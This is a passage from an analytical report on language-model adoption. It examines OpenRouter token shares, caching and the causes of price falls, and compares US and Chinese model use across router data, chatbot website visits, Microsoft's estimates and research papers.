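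The requests are so long because a language model keeps no memory between them. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) explains that an agent sends its whole context again at every step: its instructions, the descriptions of its tools, the files it has read and the history of everything it has done. If the first request has *c* tokens of input and each step adds *a* more, the total input after *n* steps is

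*T* = *cn* + *a* · *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of context and adds 1,000 at each step, its context reaches 59,000 tokens by step 50, but the router has counted 1,725,000 input tokens in total, 29 times as many. Doubling the number of steps to 100 more than triples the count, to 5,950,000.

A high token share can therefore partly reflect a model's inefficiency. If one model fixes a fault in 50 steps and a weaker one needs 100, the weaker model uses 3.4 times as many tokens for the same result.

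Processing earlier text again costs much less than processing it the first time, because a host can temporarily store the results in a cache and reuse them at the next step. OpenRouter reports that in September just under 90% of agentic tokens were cached input and only about 1% were output. People typing their own prompts keep asking new questions, so most of their tokens are new input and around 12% are output.

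In the week of November 23, agentic keys processed 8.3 tokens for every token from human keys. If 90% of the agentic tokens were cached, only 0.83 of those 8.3 were new text. If the September pattern still held, new input and output together made up at least 62% of human tokens. Under these assumptions, agents processed at most 1.3 times as much uncached text as people did.

Nobody has published the open-weight share on this basis. It would probably be lower than 78% if DeepSeek's models are typical. Zhang reports that 91% of agentic input was cached across the platform in November, and 99% on DeepSeek's own servers. At those rates, new text makes up 1% of agentic input on DeepSeek's servers and 9% across the platform. Other hosts also run DeepSeek's models and may cache less, so the size of the correction is unknown.

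### Why the average price fell by 84%

Between early January and late November, the average price of a million paid tokens on the platform fell from $0.88 to $0.14. Over the same months, paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold. As 凤凰网 points out, this does not mean that every model's list price fell by 84%. The average also falls when customers choose cheaper models, or when more of what they send is cheap to process.

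OpenRouter separates these causes with a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for dividing a total among factors that act together. The method is needed because the saving credited to each factor depends on which is counted first. In a hypothetical example, the average price starts at $1.00. Better caching alone would cut it to $0.50, a move to open-weight models alone would cut it to $0.40, and both together would cut it to $0.20. If caching comes first, it saves 50 cents and the move saves another 30. If the move comes first, it saves 60 cents and caching saves another 20. Since neither order is more correct, the Shapley method averages the savings over all possible orders, and the results always add up to the total fall in price. Here, caching gets 35 cents and the move gets 45.

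The results for the platform are as follows. The last column is calculated from the January price of 88 cents and rounded.

| Cause | Percentage points of the fall | Cents per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| More reuse of cached input | 33 | 29 |
| Customers moving to open-weight models | 28 | 25 |
| Input making up more of the tokens | 16 | 14 |
| New models launching at lower prices | about 3 | 3 |
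| Remainder | about 4 | 4 |

凤凰网 lists the first four numbers as plain percentages, so they could be shares of the fall, which would leave a fifth of the fall unexplained. They are probably percentage points, because Zhang describes the 3 that way and the remainder would then be a more plausible 4 out of 84.

Caching has such a large effect because of how hosts set their prices. On current frontier models from the big American developers, a cached token costs a tenth as much as new input and a fiftieth as much as output, or even less. OpenRouter works through the case of Claude Sonnet 5, which charges $2 per million tokens of new input, $10 for output and $0.20 for cached input. A million agentic tokens, of which 87% are cached, 12% new input and 1% output, cost

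0.87 × $0.20 + 0.12 × $2 + 0.01 × $10 = $0.51

Without caching they would cost $2.08. The calculation leaves out the extra fee that some hosts charge for first storing text in the cache. Caching has lowered costs most for agents. In the week of January 5, a million tokens cost more through agent keys than through human keys, $1.00 against $0.82. By the week of November 9, they cost less, $0.12 against $0.41.

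When a cheap new open-weight model draws customers away from a closed one, most of the saving presumably counts as a move to open-weight models. This may help explain why new models account for only 3 points in a year of constant price cuts. The categories also overlap. A customer who leaves Claude for DeepSeek's own servers switches to open weights and gets a higher rate of caching at the same time, so the decomposition has to divide the saving from one decision between two categories.

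Most of the fall came after March. YipitData found that the average dropped only about 15% in the first quarter.

Lower prices greatly increased spending at first, but later stopped increasing it. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) gives OpenRouter's estimates of price elasticity, which measures how strongly use responds to price. At a value of 1, a price cut leaves total spending unchanged. The estimate was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to mid-November. In the latest four weeks, paid tokens rose 39% from the previous four weeks, but spending did not rise. On these figures the elasticity is approaching 1, although Kedrosky describes it as falling closer and closer to zero.

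The open-weight share of tokens rose in the autumn, but the gains are less impressive than they look because customers were processing far more text for roughly the same money.

### The weekly rankings

OpenRouter updates its public ranking continuously, and the press uses it to report each week whether China or the United States is ahead. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, a typical example, reports that "global" volume on the platform was 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, 2026. Chinese models accounted for 111.16 trillion and American models for 19.21 trillion, which put China ahead for the 30th week in a row.

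The two national figures add up to 130 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens. The remaining 80 trillion or so, 38% of the total, are not assigned to either country because the national figures cover only the nine most used models, six of them Chinese and three American.

Depending on the denominator, the same week gives China quite different shares:

| Calculation | China's share |
|---|---|
| Chinese models in the top nine, out of all tokens | 53% |
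| Estimate from OpenRouter's annual report, out of all tokens | 64% to 68% |
| Chinese models in the top nine, out of the top nine | 85% |

The 53% is a minimum, because it counts all the unassigned tokens as non-Chinese. The 85% is almost certainly too high. If the true share was about two thirds, Chinese models had about 30 trillion of the 80 trillion unassigned tokens, well under half. American developers do better among models outside the top nine, which a ranking of only nine models doesn't show.

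Counting only a fixed number of top models also produces changes in the national totals that have little to do with use. In OpenRouter's table for the week to December 7, Nvidia's free Nemotron model is ninth with 4.56 trillion tokens, and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 is tenth with 3.72 trillion. If Nemotron had lost 0.85 trillion tokens, it would have dropped to tenth. The American total for the top nine would then have fallen by 21%, even though the drop in American use was only 4% of that total. In Yicai Global's table for November, the American total rose almost 30% in a week and the Chinese total fell 6.7%. Models entering or leaving the ranking may explain part of both changes.

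The unassigned share was nearly as large earlier in the autumn, in the week of September 7 to 13. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models accounted for 61.2 trillion of that week's 127 trillion tokens and American models for 21.8 trillion, which leaves 35% assigned to neither country.

Readers can also misunderstand the word "global". *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site, gives the 210 trillion as OpenRouter's worldwide total, but its headline is about Chinese models' lead in API use generally. The traffic comes from around the world, but through one company. Yicai Global is more careful, noting that the platform misses developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, models on firms' own servers, consumer apps and chatbot websites. "Call volume" is also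 a poor name for the measure, because the tables count tokens. Agents make only about a fifth of the calls.

Other published shares have similar problems. In February 2026, *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported a Chinese majority. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) reports that Chinese open models were still a small fraction of use in March and passed half only afterwards. Both cannot be right about the same total, and the 61% is probably a share of use among the top-ranked models. In June, *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) put open-weight models at 69.1% of "named" model volume, which excludes the smaller models that the public chart does not list separately.

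Some tokens cannot be assigned to a country, even in the full ranking. Developers sometimes test a model under a false name before its release, and when they do, OpenRouter lists the maker as "stealth". One such model, Tinsel Alpha, processed 686 billion tokens in the week to December 7.

The press tables and OpenRouter's annual report differ on the platform's total token volume. Yicai Global reports that weekly volume rose 8.2% to 210 trillion tokens, which implies 194 trillion the week before, but the annual report gives 182 trillion for that earlier week. OpenRouter excludes resellers' traffic from the charts in its newsletter, and a similar exclusion in the annual report might explain the difference. The gap is only about 6%, but it is another reason not to mix shares from the two series.

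### How far the figures apply elsewhere

Longpre and colleagues object to using OpenRouter as a measure of the market because its users are a narrow group and its traffic leans towards models that people cannot easily get elsewhere. A router is useful to a developer who wants to try five Chinese models in an afternoon, but a company that uses only Claude has little need of one because it can buy from Anthropic. If they are right, the platform overstates the share of open-weight models, and especially that of less established developers.

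Lambert and Brand nonetheless use OpenRouter's figures as part of their case that the usage measures agree. In their series, the Chinese share of open-weight tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026, a larger shift than in downloads or derivatives. The series covers only the ten most used open-weight models each month, so it shares a weakness with the press tables.

Downloads and OpenRouter usage give similar results for countries but not for companies. Qwen accounts for most Chinese downloads, but DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter, and no Qwen model was among the ten most used in the week to December 7. People can run Qwen's small models themselves, so they don't need to pay a router for them. Because the two measures differ so much on which Chinese company is ahead, their agreement about China does not come from a shared error. This gives some support to Lambert and Brand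 on the direction of the change. It does not answer Longpre and colleagues' objection to the percentages, since people who download models and people who rent them through a router are both more open to open-weight models than a typical corporate customer.

Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, runs a similar gateway and publishes its own index, which offers a limited comparison. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of Vercel's tokens in August 2026 and accounted for 14% of estimated spending. By the calculation used above for OpenRouter, a closed-model token cost 7.8 times as much as an open-weight one, close to the lower OpenRouter estimate. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that August was the first month in which open-weight models had a majority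 on Vercel, and that the average price per token fell 23.2%. By October the open-weight share had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

Vercel, a second platform with its own customers, reached nearly the same share within weeks of OpenRouter, so the 78% is unlikely to be due to one company's pricing or promotions. But Vercel's customers are also developers who chose a service that makes it easy to change models, so they would probably behave like OpenRouter's.

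Large firms seem to behave differently. YipitData finds that enterprises still prefer frontier models, in contrast to the rapid switching on OpenRouter. The software company Databricks has data that could test this, from thousands of enterprises that send their AI traffic through its gateway. But it charts developers' shares separately for closed and open-weight models, so the charts don't show how traffic is split between the two groups. Its spending figures also use list prices, not what customers pay.

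## Which models people use in different countries

Download and token counts show which country's models are popular, but rarely where their users live. Evidence about users' locations comes from visits to chatbot websites, data from Windows computers, research papers and the accounts of American companies on OpenRouter. American services received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot websites in August 2025, but by July 2026 American companies were sending more than half of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models. These figures differ partly because of their dates, but more because the first covers people who chat and the second companies that build software.

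### Visits to chatbot websites

*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, used web traffic from 135 countries to compare seven American chatbot services with thirteen Chinese ones. It covers April 2024 to May 2025, with some totals up to August 2025. Monthly visits rose from about 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025.

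DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Within two months, visits to Chinese services rose 460% and their share went from 3% to 13%, mostly because of DeepSeek. Visits to American services and to other Chinese services also kept growing. The published figures are consistent with growth in American visits. If Chinese services had 3 of every 100 visits before the surge, a 460% rise would give them 16.8. For that to be 13% of the total, the total must have grown to about 129, so visits to American services would have risen from 97 to about 112. DeepSeek seems to have attracted more new use than it took from ChatGPT.

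By August 2025, the Chinese services' share of visits had fallen to about half its peak. American services had 93%, which left Chinese ones at most 7%, or 570 million visits a month. If all services together had more than 4.4 billion monthly visits at the peak, Chinese services lost visits. Otherwise, they may only have grown more slowly than American ones.

Chinese services had more than 10% of visits in 30 countries and more than 20% in 11. Most of their gains were in developing countries and in countries with close political and economic ties to China. Wang and Siler-Evans look at three possible reasons why people choose one country's services over the other's, and none of them gives Chinese services much of an edge with the general public:

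- **Price.** Chinese models cost a sixth to a quarter as much as American ones, but nearly every chatbot has a free version, so most users never see the difference.
- **Language.** American models used to support more languages. Chinese developers have largely closed that gap, which removes a disadvantage but doesn't create an advantage.
- **Diplomacy.** China discusses AI with more governments than the United States does, and starts earlier. Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that embassies have much influence on which chatbot someone opens.

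Website visits miss organisations that run downloaded models, because these generate no traffic to the developer's site. Conversable Economist's *US-China Competition for AI Markets* (2026) points out this gap, which Wang and Siler-Evans acknowledge. Website visits also exclude phone app use. The figures end in August 2025, before most of the growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter, so they cannot show whether the general public followed developers in adopting them in 2026.

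### Microsoft's estimates from Windows computers

Microsoft uses diagnostic data from Windows to estimate how many people use AI in each country. Windows sends the company these data, which show visits to AI services, unless the user opts out. *Measuring AI Diffusion*, by Misra, Wang and colleagues, explains how Microsoft turns the data into a share of the working-age population (people aged 15 to 64). The estimate excludes anyone with under 90 minutes of computer use in a month, because rarely used computers would pull it down.

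An example with invented numbers shows how the rest of the method works. Suppose 30% of a country's Windows users use AI and the world average is 15%, but the country's users are only half as likely as average to share their data. Microsoft then gives the national figure and the world average equal weight, which makes 22.5%. It multiplies the result by a factor for how common computers are. If the factor is 0.6, then 13.5% of people in the country use AI on a computer.

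The last step is to add phone use. If the country's phones generate 1.2 times as much web traffic as its computers, Misra and colleagues assume the same ratio for AI use. Since 13.5% of people use AI on a computer, they estimate that 16.2% use it on a phone. Adding the two figures would count people who use both twice. To correct for this, they treat phone use and computer use as independent and subtract 13.5% × 16.2%, or 2.2%, which gives a final estimate of 27.5%. They accept that the real overlap is probably larger, and the estimate therefore somewhat too high.

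Countries with little data get a regional average, so Ethiopia, Tanzania, Burundi and five of their neighbours all have the same figure, 6.4%. Because few people in Burundi are online, dividing 6.4% by the online share of its population would mean that 55% of Burundians with internet access use AI, compared with 46% in Norway. Burundi's high rate is almost certainly a result of the averaging.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports DeepSeek's market share by country but doesn't define the market. If market share means the share of AI users who use DeepSeek, multiplying it by the share of people who use AI gives the share of each country's people who use DeepSeek.

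| | Working-age people who use AI, first half of 2025 | DeepSeek's market share | Working-age people who use DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 15.4% | 89% | 13.7% |
| Belarus | 7.6% | 56% | 4.2% |
| Russia | 7.6% | 43% | 3.3% |
| Cuba | 5.7% | 49% | 2.8% |

The figures in the last column are rough because the market shares come from a later report than the user shares. They still show that outside China even a very high market share can mean few users. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) also reports low use of AI of any kind in Belarus and Cuba.

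The data are also weakest for the countries with the highest shares. Misra and colleagues warn that Microsoft has limited data from Russia, Iran and, in part, China. Their list of 19 AI services includes only four Chinese ones and omits ByteDance's popular Doubao and Moonshot AI's Kimi. If Microsoft used the same list for its market shares, the 89% share for China is too high, because Doubao's users are missing from the total.

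Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. It says this is because the chatbot is free and needs no credit card, American services are restricted or hard to get in some markets, and Chinese companies such as Huawei promote DeepSeek through local partnerships. According to ClickOrlando, DeepSeek's popularity in many places coincides with its being the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers. Microsoft's method starts from Windows computers and scales up for phones, so it may underestimate DeepSeek's share in countries where people use the chatbot because it came with their phone.

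Microsoft has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells Copilot, a rival to DeepSeek's chatbot, and owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its report describes a race between the United States and China to spread their models, and an American company can use evidence of Chinese gains to ask for government support. But Wang and Siler-Evans used separate data and found much the same pattern, with DeepSeek strong in poorer countries and in those close to China. That pattern is more trustworthy than any one of Microsoft's percentages.

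Microsoft's data also suggest that 93% is too high an estimate of the share of the world's AI users who use American services. Misra and colleagues estimate that after DeepSeek's surge, China had more than 195 million AI users, or 20% of its working-age people, up from 8%. They estimate that 15% of working-age people worldwide used AI, or somewhat under 800 million, so about a quarter of all users were in China. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there, and most of those 195 million presumably used Chinese services. Even if the estimate for China is twice the true number, American services cannot have had 93% of users.

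Microsoft's May 2026 update, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*, reports that 17.8% of working-age people worldwide used AI in the first quarter, up from 15.1% in the first half of 2025. The share grew by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia, compared with 18% worldwide. DeepSeek did well in all three countries in 2025 and might account for the faster growth, but the update does not break down use by service, and Russia also has its own chatbots, such as Alice and GigaChat.

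### Models in research papers

Research papers name the models their authors used and often the authors' institutions, so researchers can match a model's origin to its users' location in each paper. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the full text of 21.3 million scientific articles.

Dunivin's software first uses a dictionary of 159 patterns to find possible model names in papers. "Solar" is a language model, but in most papers the word refers to energy from the sun, and a paper may discuss Llama even though its authors never ran it. Text classifiers therefore check whether an ambiguous name refers to the model, whether the authors used the model or only mentioned it, and whether the passage only discloses AI help with writing or other routine work.

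Dunivin coded 150 passages by hand for each of the first two checks and confirmed that a DeepSeek model's labels mostly matched. The DeepSeek model then labelled 1,500 passages per check to train a smaller model, SciBERT. For distinguishing use from mention, DeepSeek had an F1 score of 0.94 against the hand-coded passages, and SciBERT had 0.93 against DeepSeek's labels. (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) SciBERT's score against human judgement is probably a little lower, since its training labels included DeepSeek's mistakes.

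The dictionary matched model names in 339,787 papers. Of these, 157,446 passed all the checks and make up the final set, which covers January 2023 to June 2026.

Dunivin separates papers that use one family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, from those that use several. Most multi-family papers include an open-weight family (87.2% in 2026). Single-family papers are better evidence of preference because their authors had to choose. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of single-family papers used an open-weight family and 44.2% used GPT, down from 80.9% in 2023. Qwen's share of single-family papers was 22.0%, Llama's was 8.6% (down from 12.0% in 2025), and Mistral's was less than 1%. Chinese families made up about 60% of the open-weight choices, or roughly 27% of all single-family papers.

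For the geographical comparison, Dunivin looked at where the first and last authors work. A second, weaker indicator is whether either author has a Chinese name but no known Chinese institution. The table gives the estimated probability that a paper using only one model family uses a Chinese open-weight family, adjusted for publication date and research field.

| Link to China | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
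| Author at a Chinese institution | 2.2% | 37.1% |
| Author with a Chinese name, no known Chinese institution | 0.6% | 15.4% |
| No observed link | 0.3% | 9.2% |

Chinese open-weight models have spread well beyond China. Among papers that use a single model family and have no observed link to the country, their share has grown from almost nothing to about one in eleven. They are still four times as common in papers from Chinese institutions. Other open-weight models, such as Llama, are slightly less common in papers with Chinese affiliations (15.0%) than in papers with no link (18.5%).

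Dunivin concludes that openness does not explain the Chinese pattern, because researchers in China who valued open weights for their own sake should also use more open-weight models from other countries, and they don't. The conclusion may be right, but this test is weak. In a paper that uses only one model family, a researcher who insists on open weights and thinks Qwen is the best option will not use Llama. Chinese and foreign open-weight models together account for 52% of papers with Chinese affiliations and 28% of papers with no link to China. A preference for openness could produce that gap, but so could better Chinese-language performance or the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. Dunivin says the data cannot separate such motives.

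The missing affiliations are a more serious problem. Even after a search of authors' profiles, Dunivin had a country for only 77% of the relevant single-family papers and 39.5% of the Qwen papers from 2026. The geographical analysis therefore leaves out most of the 2026 Qwen papers, the recent papers that matter most to it, which lowers its overall open-weight share for that year from 44.0% to 35.8%. Both the 37.1% and the 9.2% are probably too low. The true gap between them depends on where the missing Qwen papers' authors work, and it is wider if most of them are in China.

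Over half of the single-family papers are mainly about computer science, so the results describe AI researchers better than scientists in general. Researchers also count as using an open-weight model whether they run Qwen on university computers or pay Alibaba to run it for them.

### American companies

American companies on OpenRouter have moved quickly to Chinese models. *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a short article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Chinese models processed about 58% of these companies' tokens in July 2026. The share had tripled since mid-January, which implies about 19% then, and first passed the American models' share in March. In early 2025, Chinese models had less than 10% and American models about 80%. DeepSeek had recently become the most popular choice.

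The article calls 58% a record but also says the share briefly reached 63% in the first week of July. Both can be true only if 58% is an average over a longer period. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites Bloomberg for roughly 60%. It says the share was below 10% a year before July 2026, while 华尔街见闻 gives early 2025 for that level. It is uncertain by several months when the rise began, but its size isn't in much doubt.

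American companies do not seem to differ much from OpenRouter's other customers in their use of Chinese models. Tunguz put open-weight models at 69% of named volume in June 2026, and Chinese developers had 83% of open-weight tokens over the year. Multiplying the two gives Chinese models 57% of the whole platform's usage. This calculation combines two different data series, and its match with the American companies' share is partly luck, but it suggests that country affects which models people use far less on OpenRouter than in research papers.

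The change looks much smaller in data from Ramp, a provider of corporate cards and expense software that tracks what its American customers spend on AI. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that 6.1% of the businesses that paid for AI in July 2026 paid for a model-serving platform, a service that sells access to open-weight and Chinese models. That share was up from 4.5% in January, but Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated.

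The 58% and 6.1% figures both describe the United States in the same month, and they are compatible because they measure different things. Ramp's 6.1% is the share of American firms paying for AI that use a router or a host in addition to buying from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The other firms buy only from such companies. OpenRouter's 58% is the share of tokens that American users of its router send to Chinese models.

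Neither figure measures the share of American businesses that use Chinese models. As an estimate of that share, 6.1% could be too high, because some customers of model-serving platforms use only American open-weight models. It could also be too low, because it leaves out firms that run open-weight models on their own servers or use them through a general cloud provider.

### Why chatbot visits and router tokens differ

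The later date of the 58% figure explains only part of the difference between the two measures. In some weeks of 2025, Chinese open-weight models already accounted for nearly 30% of OpenRouter's tokens, about four times the Chinese share of website visits in August 2025.

Price is one cause, because a person with a free ChatGPT account saves nothing by switching to DeepSeek, whereas a software company pays for every token. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) describes Lindy, an American startup with just over two dozen employees that was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll. Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, which the startup's head said was ten times cheaper, and saved millions of dollars. Switching is also easier for developers. Those who use a router may need to change only one line of code,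 though careful firms test the new model first. A chatbot user has to leave behind saved conversations and a familiar app.

The unit of measurement matters at least as much. If each turn is one request, OpenRouter's averages for October 2026 imply that a person's conversation uses roughly 21,000 tokens and an agent's uses about 9.7 million, 460 times as many.

Suppose 1,000 people each have one conversation on a chatbot website, 930 with an American service and 70 with a Chinese one. The Chinese share is 7% by visits and, if each conversation uses 21,000 tokens, also 7% by tokens. A programmer then has four agents do one job each with a Chinese model, which adds 39 million tokens to the 21 million from everyone else. The Chinese share of tokens rises to 67%, though most of what the agents send is text the model has already processed. The share of visits stays at 7% because agents send their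 requests through an API.

The two measures also cover different people. Chinese models can have a high share on OpenRouter even if American models dominate among ordinary ChatGPT users and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

South Korea shows the same split within one country, between the chatbots people use and the models developers build on. Microsoft found minimal use of DeepSeek there, and calls the country the second-largest market for ChatGPT subscriptions. Yet nearly half of the models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026 were built on Chinese models, according to the think tank count that Ma reported.

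### DeepSeek's chatbot and DeepSeek's weights

Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's spread partly to its open licence. But Microsoft's evidence is about use of DeepSeek's own service, and people who use that service don't need the weights. A student in Minsk who uses DeepSeek's website because it offers a good free chatbot that works in Belarus would have the same experience if the company had never published the weights.

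| How someone uses a DeepSeek model | Who runs the model | Data that may include it | Does it depend on published weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's website or app | DeepSeek | Website visits, Microsoft's estimates | No |
| DeepSeek's API | DeepSeek | OpenRouter, if the request goes through it | No |
| Another host's API | The host | OpenRouter, if the request goes through it | Yes, unless the host has a private deal |
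| The user's own servers | The user | Download counts, perhaps once | Yes |

DeepSeek can change its chatbot, start charging for it or block a country, and it receives everything users type. A company that runs the weights on its own servers can keep using the model whatever DeepSeek does, without sending it any text. High DeepSeek shares in Cuba or Belarus are therefore evidence that people there use a Chinese internet service, but not that anyone there can run a strong model independently.

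National figures can also miss people who use Chinese models indirectly. Lindy's customers now rely on a Chinese model without visiting a Chinese website, so neither RAND's traffic data nor Microsoft's estimates would count them as DeepSeek users. Lindy itself still depends on DeepSeek if it buys tokens through DeepSeek's API, in which case it has swapped one supplier for another. If it uses an American host, it can change hosts and keep the model. OpenRouter knows which host answers each request, so it could publish how much of the traffic to DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek's own servers. That would be a much better guide to how much the published weights matter than any of the national shares.

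## Why shares change within months

In January 2025, Meta's Llama models handled 37.4% of the open-weight tokens in the OpenRouter series that Lambert and Brand use, but by August they had disappeared from it. Changes this large are common on a router, where customers can switch models with almost no effort and a better or cheaper one comes out every few weeks. Shares are steadier where switching takes work. A developer can also lose most of its share while its customers use its models more than ever.

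### A simple model of choice

Economists often describe this kind of competition with a logit model. Each customer compares the models on quality minus price, measured in the same units, and adds a personal element, such as how well a model copes with her particular code. If the personal elements follow a certain standard distribution, the share of model *i* is

*s*ᵢ = exp(*β*(*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(*β*(*q*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ))

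Here *q* is quality, *p* is price, and *β* is sensitivity, the weight customers give to quality and price relative to personal taste. With only two models, the leader's share depends on *β* and the size of its lead.

| Lead in quality minus price | Leader's share at sensitivity 1 | Leader's share at sensitivity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% |

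When sensitivity is high, a small lead brings a large market share, but a rival's next release can quickly reverse it. At sensitivity 3, a model half a unit better than its rival has 82% of the market. If the rival's next release is one unit better than its last, the first model's share drops to 18%, even though the model itself is no worse than before.

Switching costs slow changes in share because existing customers subtract the cost of switching from the new model's value. At sensitivity 3, a rival with a one-unit lead wins 95% of first-time customers, but only 5% of existing customers if switching costs them two units.

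Switching models on OpenRouter takes one line of code and some testing. Firms that buy from a cloud company seem to switch less often. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that more than half of the firms on Microsoft's Azure platform used a single model in any given month. Most of the others sent over 90% of their usage to one model. The difficulty of switching may be the reason, but Azure also offered less choice, since OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones there during the study.

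A known weakness of the simple formula is that it implies customers who leave one model spread across the others in proportion to those models' shares. In a student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) tested this on data from August 2025 to February 2026 by allowing that customers might treat open-weight and closed models as separate groups. When the price of one product rises by 10%, use of another product in the same group rises by about 1.3% on average, and use of a product in the other group by less than 0.1%. The first effect is about 15 times the second, whereas the simple formula would make them roughly equal.

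The exact ratio is uncertain. Individual models' prices hardly changed during the period, so Lisk combined models into 20 products, whose average prices also change when customers switch between the models within them. The estimate also assumes that OpenRouter's traffic is half of the relevant market. If the share is 40%, the ratio rises to 52, and if it is a third, the method fails. But the ratio stays well above 1 wherever the method works, which suggests that DeepSeek competed with Qwen much more than with Claude.

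That would help to explain why open-weight models had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, even though Demirer and colleagues found that they cost 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Customers evidently cared about something besides price and benchmark scores, perhaps reliability, privacy or customer support.

OpenRouter suggests that in January and February 2026 only a few developers had models that worked well as agents, and that open-weight models reached that standard later in the year. By this account, open-weight models' prices were already low but began to matter for agents only once the models worked well enough.

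### Three developers on OpenRouter

Lambert and Brand's series shows how quickly individual developers can rise and fall. The percentages are shares of open-weight tokens.

| Developer | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 37.4% (January 2025) | 0% (August 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 75.6% (June 2025) | 31.1% (January 2026) |
| Xiaomi | 0% (before its December 2025 release) | 27.2% (January 2026) |

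The series covers only each month's top ten models, so Meta's share drops to zero once its last model leaves the top ten, even if people still use Llama. Demirer and colleagues, who collected data on many more models, describe Llama as holding between 1% and 10% of all tokens through 2025. The fall was still severe, and Lambert and Brand date it to the release of Llama 4 in April 2025, after which a changing group of Chinese developers took Meta's place.

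DeepSeek's case is different because it lost share while total traffic was growing fast. Its share of open-weight traffic fell from 75.6% in June to 31.1% in January, so its token count would have fallen only if open-weight traffic grew less than 2.4-fold over that period. All traffic in Lisk's data tripled in the six months from late August, so DeepSeek may well have processed more text in January than in June.

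Xiaomi had no established customer base, yet its MiMo-V2-Flash reached that share by the month after its release. The choice model predicts this when sensitivity is high and switching is easy. Turnover was just as fast among the most used models of all kinds. The ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of its tokens, according to Demirer and colleagues, and none had existed in February.

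Llama's share of new derivatives fell almost as fast as its share on OpenRouter, from a peak in August 2024 to about 10% by roughly May 2025, but then it stopped falling. Lambert and Brand found that Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about 10% until March 2026, although Meta and Google released few new models in that time.

The measure counts only new derivatives, so a buildup of old ones cannot explain this. The likelier reason is that switching models takes work. Someone who fine-tunes Llama has training scripts, tests and hardware that suit it, and would have to redo much of that setup for Qwen.

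### Discounts and free offers

OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026 were close to an experiment on price. The company launched three closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, on 9 July. From 27 July to 14 August it offered Luna and Terra at half price through OpenRouter, while Sol stayed at full price. On 30 July it cut its list prices by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheap Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices.

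OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* gives the change in daily tokens. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two and ignores the first three days, when the discount was only 50%.

| Model | Price from 30 July, relative to launch | Daily tokens, relative to before | Implied spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Terra | 40% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times |
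| Sol | 100% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

Because all three models launched on the same day, Sol's growth gives some idea of how use would have grown without a discount. The price cuts had a very large effect on tokens and a modest one on spending, so a developer can gain a high token share by cutting prices.

OpenRouter also reports that 32% of the customers who used Luna or Terra during the offer kept using them in the six days after it ended, and that the two models' daily tokens were 38% higher than during the offer. Many customers may have stayed for the price rather than out of loyalty, because the list-price cuts remained in force and Luna still cost a fifth of its launch price.

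Free offers are common among open-weight models, and they can take a model to the top of the weekly rankings. Dataconomy attributes part of the sudden rise of MiniMax M2.5 in February 2026 to two coding tools, Kilo Code and Cline, which offered it free for a limited time. The model also scored 80.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software engineering, nearly matching the 80.8% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so it might have risen without the free offers. In one ranking from March, a free model from the Chinese company StepFun was second with 1.53 trillion tokens a week.

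Hy3 preview, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, topped OpenRouter's weekly ranking in late May, after its free offer had ended. OpenRouter's *Tencent* (2026), the product page for the free version, gives 22 April as its release date and 8 May as its last day. *The mysterious Hy3 LLM is topping OpenRouter Model Rankings* (2026) notes that all of the late-May use came from paying customers. The free offer may have helped people discover Hy3, but it cannot have inflated that week's count.

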